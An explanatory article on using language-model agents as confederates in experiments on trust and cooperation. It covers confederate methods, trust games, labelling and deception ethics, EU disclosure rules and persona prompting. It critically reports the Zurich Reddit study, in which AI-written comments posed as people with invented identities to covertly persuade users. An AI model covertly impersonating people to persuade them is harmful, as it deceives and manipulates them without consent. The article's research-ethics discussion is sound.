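# AI agents as confederates in experiments on trust, cooperation and moral judgement

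## What a confederate does and why researchers want an adjustable one

In psychology and experimental economics, a confederate is a person who plays a part set by the researcher while interacting with a real participant, who usually believes the confederate is another volunteer. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have increasingly given this part to large language models. An AI confederate is a software agent in that role, whether or not participants know it is software. Researchers use these agents to study trust, cooperation and moral judgement, typically by changing one trait, such as the agent's warmth or selfishness, and trying to keep everything else constant. They hope to control what each participant encounters. Researchers don't yet know how much control they get, or how much they lose in realism, unbiased responses and the ability to repeat the study later.

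The classic example is Solomon Asch's study of conformity, which Asch first ran at Swarthmore College in 1951. He put eight male students in a room and showed them two cards, one with a single line and the other with three lines labelled A, B and C. Each student said aloud which of the three matched the single line. Seven of the eight were confederates with instructions on what to answer, and the seating made the real participant speak last. On 12 of the 18 rounds all seven confederates gave the same wrong answer. Students who judged the lines without a group got them wrong less than 1% of the time. Participants who had just heard seven wrong answers went wrong on about a third of those rounds, and about three quarters of them did so at least once. (Most answers were still correct, which textbooks tend to leave out.)

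*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hardly anyone misjudges the lines when alone, so Asch could attribute the wrong answers to social pressure. He could also vary one feature of the confederates at a time. A single confederate giving wrong answers had little effect, two or three raised conformity a good deal, and adding more than three made no further difference. When one confederate answered correctly, only about 5% of participants kept following the majority.

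Seven strangers would almost never agree on a wrong line by themselves, so researchers needed confederates to get these results. In *Language in dialogue*, a review of confederates in research on conversation, Kuhlen and Brennan (2012) see a compelling reason to use confederates when a situation is too rare to study any other way. The confederate is then "a sort of stimulus or independent variable", much like the cards.

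### Why the partner has to stay the same

Confederates also solve a more ordinary problem, which is that each person's behaviour in an interaction depends partly on the other's. For example, people tend to smile back at a partner who smiles a lot, as Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2015) note in *Studying social interactions through immersive virtual environment technology*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether anxious people are less trusting, and pairs each anxious volunteer with another volunteer. If anxious people make their partners a little colder, the researcher can't tell whether low trust comes from the anxiety or from the cold partner. Measuring the partner's behaviour and correcting for it afterwards works poorly, because people influence each other through words, face and posture at once and nobody knows which cues to measure. Standard statistical tests also assume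 that one person's data are independent of another's, which is false for two people talking.

A partner who treats every participant alike removes the problem. So does a vignette, which is a written description of a partner the participant only imagines meeting. Vignettes give researchers nearly complete control, but people may not act as they imagine they would.

Human confederates can treat participants only roughly alike. For *Socially Anxious Individuals Get a Second Chance After Being Disliked*, researchers trained five young men for four hours to be reserved but friendly. In one task, each man had to limit his answers to three pieces of information and could take the initiative only after seven seconds of silence. Raters who watched the videos gave the men's friendliness in the waiting room an average of 7.1 on a nine-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Some of that spread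 may be noise in the ratings, but some participants probably met a warmer man than others did. Looks and voices also vary when a study needs several confederates. In *Processing Code-Switches in the Presence of Others*, an experiment on reading sentences that mix two languages, 16 women filled two roles.

Confederates may also know what the researcher hopes to find, and can reveal it through a pause or a glance. Researchers try to keep them ignorant of the hypothesis, but the set-up sometimes makes that impossible. This happened in *Variation in Interactive Gestures by Visual Occlusion and Topic Complexity*, where one psychology student played the confederate for three months. The researchers kept her performance steady with regular training sessions, in which she discussed key papers on gesture. The sessions may well have made her a smoother partner, but they must also have taught her more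 about the theory under test.

Using the same confederates repeatedly can also distort results. Kuhlen and Brennan compare two nearly identical experiments in which participants retold short stories. In each story a character used either a typical tool or an odd one, for instance stabbing someone with a knife or with an ice pick. The experiments tested whether speakers would take more care to mention the ice pick when the listener had no picture of it. In the first, from 1987, two confederates played the listener over 80 sessions, and whether the listener had a picture made no difference. In the second, from 2002, the listeners were new to the stories, and speakers did adjust to them. The likely explanation is that the confederates knew the stories by heart and somehow showed it, so speakers had no needs to adjust to. Brennan ran the second experiment, so the review isn't neutral on this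 point, but its case is strong. Playing the same part so many times is also tiring and expensive, and a tired actor presumably gives a flatter performance.

Even a well-played part may convey something other than the trait the researcher intended. *How social opinion influences syntactic processing* describes two experiments by Balcetis and Dale on whether people copy the sentence structures of a partner they like. In the first, the confederate seemed nice or mean from how they described themselves, and participants mostly copied the nice one more. In the second, the confederate was either patient with a fumbling experimenter or complained, and participants copied the mean one more. The two portrayals of meanness evidently differed in some other way that affected copying.

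A strict script solves some of these problems but makes others worse. Scripted lines can sound wooden, and a confederate who keeps to them cannot respond to what the participant has just said. Kuhlen and Brennan describe work by Brown-Schmidt in which listeners in live conversation kept track of which partner had used which name for an object, but listeners who heard recordings of the same confederates did not. Participants may also see through the arrangement. In one replication of Asch's study, between 39% and 61% guessed its purpose.

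### From scripted players to language models

Researchers have been replacing the human actor for decades. The simplest substitute is a computer player that follows a fixed rule in a game. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025), a history of the field, reports that many such players were used in the experiments on cooperation that spread through economics in the early 2000s. The rules can be very simple. Shirado and Christakis added players that behaved partly at random to groups solving a colour-matching puzzle, and the groups did better because the randomness pushed people out of poor solutions. A rule-following player behaves exactly the same way with every participant, but it can't hold a conversation. Chat programs have existed since Eliza in 1966, but none before the recent language models could talk sensibly about whatever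 a participant brought up.

Another approach is the "Wizard of Oz" study, in which the participant believes that a computer is replying but an experimenter types the answers. The experimenter can follow preset rules for responding to the participant's last remark, but the conversation then sounds only as natural as those rules allow. Without such rules, the experimenter's behavior tends to vary as any human confederate's does, although communicating by text at least hides their face and voice.

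Virtual humans, computer-generated figures that look and move like people, arrived on desktop screens in the 1990s and moved into headsets about a decade later. In a 2015 review, Bombari and colleagues make a good case that people respond to them socially. Participants kept a greater distance from a virtual human who looked them in the eye, as they do with strangers, although reactions in virtual settings were weaker than in real ones. Researchers could now control the partner's height, race and facial expression. Speech remained the weak point, and the review listed smoother communication among the challenges.

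Language models can hold the conversations that scripted confederates can't. In *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* (2026), Becker, de Jong and colleagues put an "AI leader" named Charlie in charge of 172 people who were paid to write a social media post. In half the design, the prompt told the model to lead charismatically, with nine techniques such as metaphors and contrasts. In the other half, it told the model to be logical and neutral but still positive, so that the comparison would not be between a good boss and a bad one. Participants sent Charlie about three messages each, on whatever they liked, and got relevant answers. A fixed script could hardly have covered such open-ended messages, and a human actor would have had to be charismatic in session after session.

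Such an agent can also pass for a person, at least in text. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a Turing test in which judges often mistook models for humans when researchers had given the models a persona prompt (written instructions to play a particular character), and far less often when they hadn't.

Researchers who use a language model as a confederate give up exact repetition. The model picks its words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In the software that Becker and colleagues built, temperature runs from 0 to 2, and low values make replies more predictable. But even a perfectly predictable model would produce different conversations, because participants write different things to it. In Asch's experiment, every participant heard the same letter from the same seven people, whereas two people who meet Charlie share only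 the instructions behind Charlie's replies. This is a loss compared with a recording or a rule-following player, but much less clearly a loss compared with a human confederate, who also improvises and whose instructions nobody can copy and run again later. Even with the same instructions, later reruns may differ from the original because, as Holme and Tsvetkova note, models change quickly and their answers vary at random.

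### Confederates and simulated participants

Language models also serve in behavioural research as simulated participants, which stand in for the person under study and are easy to confuse with AI confederates. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, rebuilds Asch's experiment with a model in the last seat. The model reads the same wrong answer from seven peers before giving its own, so the experiment measures the model's conformity rate. An AI confederate would instead be one of the seven peers, helping researchers measure how often a person conforms.

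The two uses need different evidence. To learn about people from simulated participants, a researcher has to show that the model responds as people do, and *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) warns against assuming this. The results so far are mixed. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models the same survey experiment on judging accuracy that people had taken. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size. A study with an AI confederate avoids this problem in one respect, because all its measurements come from real people, but the researcher still has to show that those people interacted with the kind of partner the study intended.

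Behrend and Landers (2025), in *Participant Interactions with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the uses of language models in surveys and experiments into five types: research assistant, adaptive content creator, external resource, conversation partner and research confederate. All five are for studies with human participants, and none involves simulating participants. The last two are similar, since the participant can chat with a model in both. The difference, as the word "confederate" suggests, is that a confederate plays a part in the researcher's design. Garvey and Blanchard (2025), in *Generative AI as a Research Confederate*, also use "confederate" for the agents that their software sets up.

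### The case for an adjustable partner

Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, propose using AI agents as "highly controlled" confederates whose attributes a researcher can vary systematically. Their example is a study of how a teammate's personality affects people's trust in it. The participant has a real, fairly unstructured conversation with the teammate, which also helps to hide that it isn't human. Henning and Camerer expect this approach to isolate people's biases and preferences "with greater precision than ever before".

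That is a position paper's forecast, and another finding in the same paper gives some reason for caution. When Camerer's group let language models trade in an experimental market without steering them towards any character, the models priced assets close to their true value. Human traders in the same market typically drive prices up to about three times that value before a crash. So a model with no trait setting already has tendencies of its own that differ from an average person's, and a personality prompt adds to them without removing them.

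Costello's slides, *Integrating Generative AI into Experiments*, reach a similar proposal by comparing two older methods. Laboratory experiments with people are flexible and realistic, but they are expensive and hard to repeat, and most of what happens goes unrecorded. Online surveys are cheap and easy to repeat, but impersonal and inflexible. Costello thinks AI partners can combine the strengths of both. He calls such a partner a "confederate+", an agent that responds to each participant and is "variable along pre-specified axes, standardized on others". He and his colleagues had already used a model in something like this role. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, argued about it with the model for three rounds, and rated their belief before and after.

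The same slides include a warning that applies to almost every study of this kind. Researchers cannot fully control a model or interpret what it is doing, and a change in the prompt does not produce an identical change in behaviour. If a researcher changes "cold" to "warm" in the prompt, the agent may also write longer messages and agree more readily, and participants may be reacting to those differences. Changing "slightly selfish" to "very selfish" may have almost no effect in one conversation and a large effect in another. A one-word edit may therefore produce partners that differ in many ways, much like the two mean confederates of Balcetis and Dale.

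Still, a researcher can give an AI agent traits that would be awkward to ask of an actor. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), a study with 127 participants in China, groups of people and AI agents worked towards shared descriptions of abstract figures. The agents had a "high adoption" trait in one condition and a "high persistence" trait in another, and made up a third of the group in both. Each of these conditions had only 16 human participants, a small sample for comparing them.

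### The two games

Much of the work on trust and cooperation uses two simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's payoff is T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, or S for cooperating with a defector. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S.

Suppose a participant named Ana and her partner each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If her partner cooperates, Ana gets $3 for cooperating or $5 for defecting. If her partner defects, she gets nothing for cooperating or $1 for defecting. She therefore earns more by defecting, whatever her partner does. Her partner faces the same payoffs. If both defect, each gets $1 instead of the $3 they would have gotten by cooperating.

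Over many rounds, Ana's choices will depend on how her partner has treated her, so researchers often want to control the partner's moves. They can do this with a decision rule, such as "cooperate first, then copy Ana's last move". In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played the game against a rule-based agent, a language model and an opponent presented as human but played by the experimenter. Comparisons like this are relevant to the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with a machine than with a person.

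The trust game has a sender and a receiver. Suppose the sender starts with $10 and passes on $6. The experimenter triples the $6 to $18, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If the receiver returns $8, the sender finishes with $12 and the receiver with $10. If the receiver keeps everything, the sender is left with $4. Researchers usually read the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

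An AI confederate can play either the sender or the receiver. As receiver, it might always return a fixed fraction r of the tripled money. A sender who passes x dollars then finishes with 10 − x + 3rx dollars, which is more than the original $10 only if r is greater than one third. The researcher can therefore set the agent's generosity to an exact number and use the language model only for the conversation. Many trait settings for the conversation come from the Big Five, a standard description of personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An agreeable agent and a disagreeable one could then return the same share of the money, and any difference in what people send them would have to come from the conversation.

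## Deciding what the agent represents and what participants are told

The agreeable and disagreeable trust-game partners described above could serve three different studies. One researcher might study how people treat an agreeable person, and use software only because it is more consistent than an actor. Another might study how people treat an agreeable AI. A third might measure how much people's behaviour depends on whether they think the partner is a person or a machine.

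Three kinds of study could run the same software but need different agent labels. The agent label is what the researcher tells participants about their partner, for example "another participant" or "an AI". To study how people treat a person, the researcher needs participants to believe that their partner is human, and must either hire people or give the software a false label. To study how people treat an AI, the researcher can label the software truthfully. To measure the effect of the label itself, the researcher has to use both labels for the same partner, so one of them will be false.

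Researchers can easily answer one of these questions and report the result as an answer to another. If people send more money to an agreeable agent that they know is an AI, the finding is about how people respond to AIs. Extending it to agreeable people assumes that participants would respond to them in the same way, which may be wrong.

### What each comparison identifies

The table below shows each combination of actual partner and stated partner. The dollar amounts are invented averages of how much of their $10 participants send in the trust game.

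| | Researcher says "a person" | Researcher says "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is a person** | True label: $6.00 | False label (Wizard of Oz): $4.80 |
| **Partner is an AI** | False label (cover story): $5.50 | True label: $4.00 |

In the bottom row, the software is the same and only the label changes, so the label accounts for the whole $1.50 difference. In the top row, a human is behind both labels, and the label's effect is $1.20. The two effects can differ because a label may matter more when the conversation already sounds a little mechanical.

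In the left column, all participants are told that their partner is a person, so the $0.50 difference comes from how people and the AI actually behave. It shows how well the AI stands in for a person. In the right column, where participants think they are dealing with a machine, the difference between human and AI partners is $0.80.

A researcher who refuses to lie can compare only the $6.00 with the $4.00. That $2.00 gap is realistic, since it is what people would show towards real people and real AIs, but it mixes behaviour with label:

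6.00 − 4.00 = (6.00 − 5.50) + (5.50 − 4.00)

Without at least one of the false-label cells, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from each.

Telling participants that the agent is an AI can also change the effect of its trait settings. Suppose agreeableness raises the amount participants send by $1.00 when they think the agent is a person, but by $0.40 when they know it is an AI. The label then reduces the effect of agreeableness by $0.60. If the label instead lowered every amount equally, a study with a truthful label would still correctly measure how much more participants send to agreeable people.

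In games played for money, labelling a partner as an AI rather than a person usually also changes who benefits. Money sent to a person may make that person richer, whereas software has no use for it. Participants might send an AI less for that reason alone. A researcher can separate this effect from that of the label itself by telling participants that the AI plays on behalf of a real person, and then paying that person what the AI earns.

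Participants may respond differently to two true labels for the same agent, such as "Charlie, an AI" and "an automated assistant". Greussing, Gaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, warn that the term "artificial intelligence" can give people false expectations of what an agent can do. They also cite an experiment by Voorveld and Araujo in which a virtual assistant with a human name was more persuasive than one without a name.

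Differences in wording can confound an otherwise sound comparison. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes an experiment in which Reddit users received awards from accounts presented as either a bot or a person. The same automated procedure ran both accounts, as in the bottom row of the table. But the bot's profile began "I'm a bot, beep boop", while the other account described itself as "a longtime fan and lurker", so any difference in how users responded could have been a reaction to the joke rather than to the bot label.

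### Two theories of whether the label matters

According to the Computers Are Social Actors framework, which Clifford Nass and colleagues developed in the 1990s, people automatically apply social rules to machines. A computer that responds to what they do triggers the habits they use with other people, so they are polite to it or apply gender stereotypes to it even though they know it is a machine. If this is right, telling participants that a confederate is an AI should make little difference to how they behave, and the AI can stand in for a person without a cover story.

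The Threshold Model of Social Influence, which Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s, gives the label a larger role. It distinguishes avatars, which are virtual characters that a person controls, from agents, which a computer controls. According to the model, avatars influence people more because people perceive more agency in them, meaning that avatars seem more vividly like persons. Realistic behaviour can make up for low agency, so a character that people know to be software has to act more like a human before they respond to it socially. Automatic responses require less agency and realism than deliberate ones.

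The two theories make more similar predictions for language models, whose conversation might be realistic enough to cross the threshold even when they are labelled as AI. The predictions should still differ most for slow, deliberate choices, such as how much money to send.

In *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, Rubo and Neumann (2025) describe two meta-analyses of studies that compared avatars with agents. Participants reported a stronger sense of being with someone when a human supposedly controlled their partner, but they didn't behave differently. These results seem to partly support each theory. However, in many of the studies a computer controlled the character under both labels. Participants who saw through the false label knew that they had a machine partner either way, so they had no reason to behave differently.

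Disbelief can shrink an effect considerably. If 60% of participants believe that an AI is a person, and the rest treat it as an AI, then a true label effect of $2.50 will show up as only $1.50. If nobody believes it, the effect disappears, and the result looks like support for Computers Are Social Actors. (Suspicion can bias results in other ways too, for instance when participants act out what they think the researcher expects.)

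### Telling participants that their partner is a person

This problem affects most of the older literature. Rubo and Neumann report that 19 of the 20 studies in one of the two meta-analyses used deceptive instructions. Some researchers tried to make the story convincing by showing participants supposedly live footage of the other person, making them wait for another participant to take control, or leaving the room to "check" on the person supposedly operating the character.

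Few of them found out whether participants believed the story. Some never asked, and others asked only whether participants had understood the situation. Where researchers did measure belief, it was sometimes only moderate, even when the two labels produced a statistically significant difference.

Researchers can also deceive participants in the opposite direction, as in Wizard of Oz studies, where a hidden experimenter poses as a machine. Greussing and colleagues note that the resulting interaction is at least partly a conversation between two humans. Rubo and Neumann give the example of the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants perform a task in front of a committee. In some virtual versions, researchers told participants that they were alone with a computer-generated committee while experimenters listened from another room or behind a one-way mirror. Any stress might then have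 come from a suspicion that real people were listening.

Rubo and Neumann think researchers should avoid false labels where possible. False labels weaken the researcher's control, because participants differ in whether they believe them and in how they react to discovering the deception. In the long run, they also lead people to distrust psychologists. Rubo and Neumann argue that this deception is less necessary than it used to be, because a modern chatbot may be realistic enough to draw complex social reactions even when people know what it is. Some ethicists want people always to know when they are talking to a language model, since it can give them misinformation that no experimenter approved.

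They prefer a design that compares people introduced as people with AIs introduced as AIs. But they acknowledge that some questions require identical stimuli under the labels "human" and "AI", so they accept that deceptive designs may still have a place in the field.

The strength of the reply depends on the research question. It is strong in studies of the machine penalty, because a truthful comparison would not show whether participants were reacting to the partner being a machine or to its being less pleasant to interact with. It has no force in a study of how people treat a warm AI, because the true label is already the right one. A study of how people treat a warm person could use a truthful AI label only if the label did not change the effect of warmth. Someone would have to test that, probably with a false label, before other studies could rely on it.

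Researchers can sometimes avoid lying by not telling participants which kind of partner they have. If half the partners in a session are people and half are AIs, the researcher can truthfully tell everyone that they might get either. All participants then start with the same belief, so comparing the two kinds of partner shows the effect of the partners' behaviour. However, no participant in such a study will simply assume they are talking to a person, and the announcement may lead them to look for signs of a machine.

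When a study does need people to believe in a human partner, the researcher can let them meet one. In *Temporal binding is enhanced in social contexts* (Vogel, Jording and colleagues, 2021), each participant met a confederate of the same gender and similar age. The two spent several minutes together, and a rigged coin toss gave the participant the active role. The confederate then supposedly went to sit at an eye-tracker in the next room, but a computer made all the partner's moves from then on. Participants pressed an arrow key to tell their partner where to look, and estimated how long the eyes on the screen took to move.

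The researchers worked hard to convince participants that the partner was a person. Before each round with the "person", the screen showed a message about connecting to the partner's computer, and an experimenter made a scripted phone call to the supposed second room. The program also made a mistake in one trial out of six so that the partner would seem human. Even so, the researchers had to exclude four of 28 participants in the first experiment and four of 36 in the second, or one in eight overall, because they didn't believe the story.

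In the second experiment, Vogel and colleagues separately varied whether participants were told that a person or a computer was responding, and whether they saw a simple face or the same shapes in an abstract pattern. Participants judged the delay to be shorter when they believed a person was responding or when they saw a face, but the two together did not shorten it further. A face therefore had this effect even when participants were truthfully told that a computer was responding, as Computers Are Social Actors would predict. The result may not extend to trusting someone with money, which is a very different task from estimating fractions of a second.

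The same arrangement would suit a language model. A confederate could greet the participant and leave, and the model could then write the messages. Because the confederate would perform for only a few minutes and wouldn't need to know which trait setting came next, this would avoid much of the inconsistency of human actors. But the participant would already have formed an impression of the confederate, so cold messages after a friendly greeting might seem strange. Staging a meeting is also a more elaborate deception than a false statement on a screen.

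### Consent, debriefing and the norm against deception

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception if the value of the study justifies it and no honest method would work. Researchers must then explain the deception to participants as early as is feasible, which is called debriefing.

Experimental economists are stricter, and their leading journals generally reject studies that lie to participants. Economic experiments depend on people believing that the money and the other players are real. If some laboratories lie, volunteers may stop believing any of them. Economists tend to tolerate omissions more than false statements. The trust game and the prisoner's dilemma are standard tools in economics, so a study that presents software as "another participant" in these games may be acceptable to a psychology journal but not to an economics one.

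Researchers can often withhold an agent's trait setting without lying, because truthfully telling participants what the agent is doesn't oblige them to reveal how it was set up. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants agreed to talk to an AI chatbot called Day that mimicked human behaviour. The researchers didn't mention the conversational strategies they had given Day because they first wanted to hear how participants explained its behaviour. They revealed the strategies in stages during an interview, then explained the whole design and let participants withdraw their data. A researcher could withhold an AI confederate's warmth or selfishness setting in the same way.

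Consent forms can also warn of a risk without giving away the hypothesis. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) told participants that they would be talking to an AI and that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone whose AI partner had argued for a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) warned participants during consent that they might encounter persuasive information, but didn't reveal that the chatbot itself was trying to persuade them. A system also alerted the researchers instantly to sensitive or unsafe exchanges.

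Precautions like these matter more with a language model than with a scripted actor, because the model may make claims that nobody planned. Researchers have to correct those claims too when they debrief participants, and a standard debriefing sheet written before the study can't cover all of them.

Debriefing is hardest in field experiments. The researchers who gave out awards on Reddit didn't ask for consent, because they wanted realistic reactions. They decided not to send private messages afterwards, because they thought users would probably not remember the award, and planned a public post on Reddit instead. Many of the users will presumably never see the post, though that may not matter much for an unexpected award.

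### The University of Zurich experiment

What participants are told mattered a great deal in the best-known controversy over AI confederates. Researchers at the University of Zurich had language models write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to measure how often the comments changed people's minds. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* dates the experiment to the four months from November 2024 to March 2025. Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules banned AI-generated comments.

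The accounts posed as people and invented life stories to suit their arguments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) mentions personas including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* describes the manipulation as highly personal, and as more politically targeted than a Facebook study that caused an uproar in 2014. In that study, researchers altered more than 689,000 users' feeds to influence their emotions. The Reddit researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

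A university ethics committee reviewed the project in advance. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers didn't follow the recommendations.

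The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

The researchers were partly right about feasibility. People who know that an AI wrote a comment may read it differently, so a study with full disclosure would have answered a different question. But the researchers had options that didn't require experimenting on people who never agreed to it. They could have recruited volunteers for online debates and told them that some of the other debaters might be AIs. They could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They could also have used a downloaded copy of the forum, as OpenAI had already done to test its models' persuasiveness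 without posting anything. These options have limitations, since volunteers know that they are in a study and old posts can't show whether a new argument would change a user's mind.

Individual consent might not have been enough either. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, raises the possibility that covert AI agents harm a community as well as the individuals who talk to them. People go to r/ChangeMyView to argue with other people, and they now have reason to doubt that they are. A researcher can debrief everyone who met the confederate in a laboratory, but on a forum the harm also reaches people who never talked to it.

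The invented lives also made the results harder to interpret. Labelling an agent "a rape victim" gives readers much more specific information than labelling it "a person". A reader who changes their mind may be responding to the argument or to the supposed experience behind it, and the researchers would have needed to vary the two separately to tell which.

### The European Union's duty to disclose

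Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it into service under its own name, so a university that builds its own chatbot could be one. People have to know by the start of the first interaction, so telling them in a debriefing is too late. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

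The dates have caused some confusion because the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, reminded businesses that Article 50 was still going ahead. Providers of older systems were given until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. That extension has now ended, and it never applied to the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

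The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include an example very close to an AI confederate, in which researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation don't have to disclose the AI. By the same reasoning, telling participants that an AI confederate is a person wouldn't breach Article 50. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

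The exemption ends if the same system also serves another purpose. A laboratory that builds its own agent on top of a commercial language model probably qualifies, because Article 50 applies to the finished system and doesn't explicitly cover the model underneath. A study that uses an ordinary consumer chatbot, or a company's live customer-service agent, is much less likely to qualify. The Act's other exemption, for testing before release, doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A computer player that only follows a simple decision rule may not count as an AI system, although the Commission's examples are out-of-office emails and automatic quick replies, not players in economic games.

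Researchers who qualify for the exemption still have to follow data protection law and the ethical standards of their field. The Zurich agents might well have qualified if the rules had been in force and the researchers had built them only for the study. But Reddit and the forum's moderators would still have had the same complaints.

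## Setting one trait in an AI agent

After deciding what the agent represents, researchers have to give it the trait they want to study. They can write its lines in advance, fix its moves with a decision rule while a language model generates its dialogue, describe a character in a prompt, train the model further, or alter the model's internal activity as it runs. This list runs roughly from the most direct control over what participants encounter to the least.

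### Scripts and decision rules

With a fixed script, all participants in the same condition read the same messages, and only their replies vary. The researcher might write a warm and a cold version of each line, and could add any number of levels in between.

Because a strict script can't respond to the participant, researchers sometimes loosen it. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), two agents played colleagues or relatives in a group discussion. The researchers scripted most of the agents' lines for consistency and let a model write a few parts using the participant's personal details. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, left more to the model. A human and a language model followed the same seven-day agenda for building trust over WhatsApp, and on the last day each tried to persuade the participant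 to install a harmless app. The agenda fixed the overall course of the week, but two participants could still have had partners who sounded quite different.

A decision rule fixes the agent's moves instead of its words. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) describes several standard rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. "Tit for tat", the rule from the earlier example, copies the other player's last move. "Grim" cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used fixed rules like these as opponents for language models, so that no difference between the models could come from an opponent adapting to them. Similarly, a tit-for-tat partner will make the same moves with any two human participants who make the same choices.

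A rule lets the researcher vary the trait in very small steps, as with the share returned in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent could respond to a defection by cooperating with probability q, where q = 0 is tit for tat and q = 1 is unconditional cooperation.

### Persona prompts

If the researcher uses only a persona prompt, the model determines both what the agent says and which moves it makes. The researcher holds constant only the instructions, the model and its settings.

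The simplest prompts name a type of person. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, had GPT-3.5 play economic games as characters such as a "ruthless equities trader" or a "selfless philanthropist". Altruistic and cooperative characters were more generous than a control character, and selfish and competitive ones were less generous. But the four kinds of description produced only about two distinct levels of generosity, because the altruistic characters didn't clearly differ from the cooperative ones, or the selfish from the competitive. A trader and a philanthropist also differ in occupation, and participants who learned an agent's occupation might react to it.

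Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, developed a more finely graded method. They started from adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five, and extended the list to 104. To set extraversion, for example, the researcher takes pairs of opposites such as "silent" and "talkative" or "timid" and "bold". They then choose one of nine levels:

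1. extremely silent
2. very silent
3. silent
4. a bit silent
5. neither silent nor talkative
6. a bit talkative
7. talkative
8. very talkative
9. extremely talkative

The prompt applies the same level to every adjective pair for the trait. At level 4, it describes the character as "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on, and at level 7 as "extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold". These words follow a short, unrelated biography, and the prompt doesn't mention the other four traits. To set all five traits independently, the researcher includes adjectives for each trait at its own level. Using only the highest and lowest levels gives 2⁵ = 32 possible characters.

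Serapio-García and colleagues had the models answer a 300-item personality questionnaire in character. Raising the prompted level of agreeableness from lowest to highest moved GPT-4o's median agreeableness score from 1.07 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct moved only from 2.33 to 3.27. Prompts that set five traits at once had less control over all the models' scores, although GPT-4o's still moved by at least 2.5 points on average.

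The method also worked when the models wrote social media posts in character and a separate program estimated personality from the text. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the trait level set in the prompt and the level estimated from the posts was 0.89 for agreeableness and 0.74 for neuroticism. These were single posts, but a confederate has to stay in character through a whole conversation.

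The nine levels are in order, but they may not be evenly spaced. Going from "a bit kind" to "kind" may change the agent more than going from "very kind" to "extremely kind". A level also doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, gave six models the same high and low settings and found pronounced differences in how the models expressed them.

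In games, some of the adjectives used to set a trait also describe how to play. The list for agreeableness includes "generous", "honest", "unselfish" and "cooperative". A researcher who uses all of them in a trust game has told the agent to return more money, and can't then attribute participants' behaviour to the agent's pleasant manner. Leaving out these words would help, but an agent described as kind and sympathetic may still play generously.

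A control condition also needs a prompt that sets the trait. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2023 and early 2024 play trust games as selfish players, as unselfish players or with no persona. ChatGPT-4 with no persona generally showed more trust and reciprocity than human players. Researchers who want an average partner would probably do better with an explicit middle setting, such as "neither stingy nor generous", than with no persona, but they would still have to test it.

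Researchers disagree about whether persona prompts change what models do or only how they describe themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable, then gave them a questionnaire and a conformity test. In the test, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. The prompt greatly raised the models' agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on how often they gave in to the user. In Ou and colleagues' trust games, by contrast, the persona affected behavior more than the model or the version of the game did.

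The two results may be compatible. "Selfish" is almost an instruction about how to divide money, whereas a model told to be agreeable has to infer that agreeable people give in more. A prompt that names the behaviour seems more likely to produce it than one that names a broad trait. But Ou and colleagues also found that models reacted to their partner's moves in ways that seemed random. So a prompt may make an agent more or less generous overall without determining how it responds to betrayal.

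### Fine-tuning

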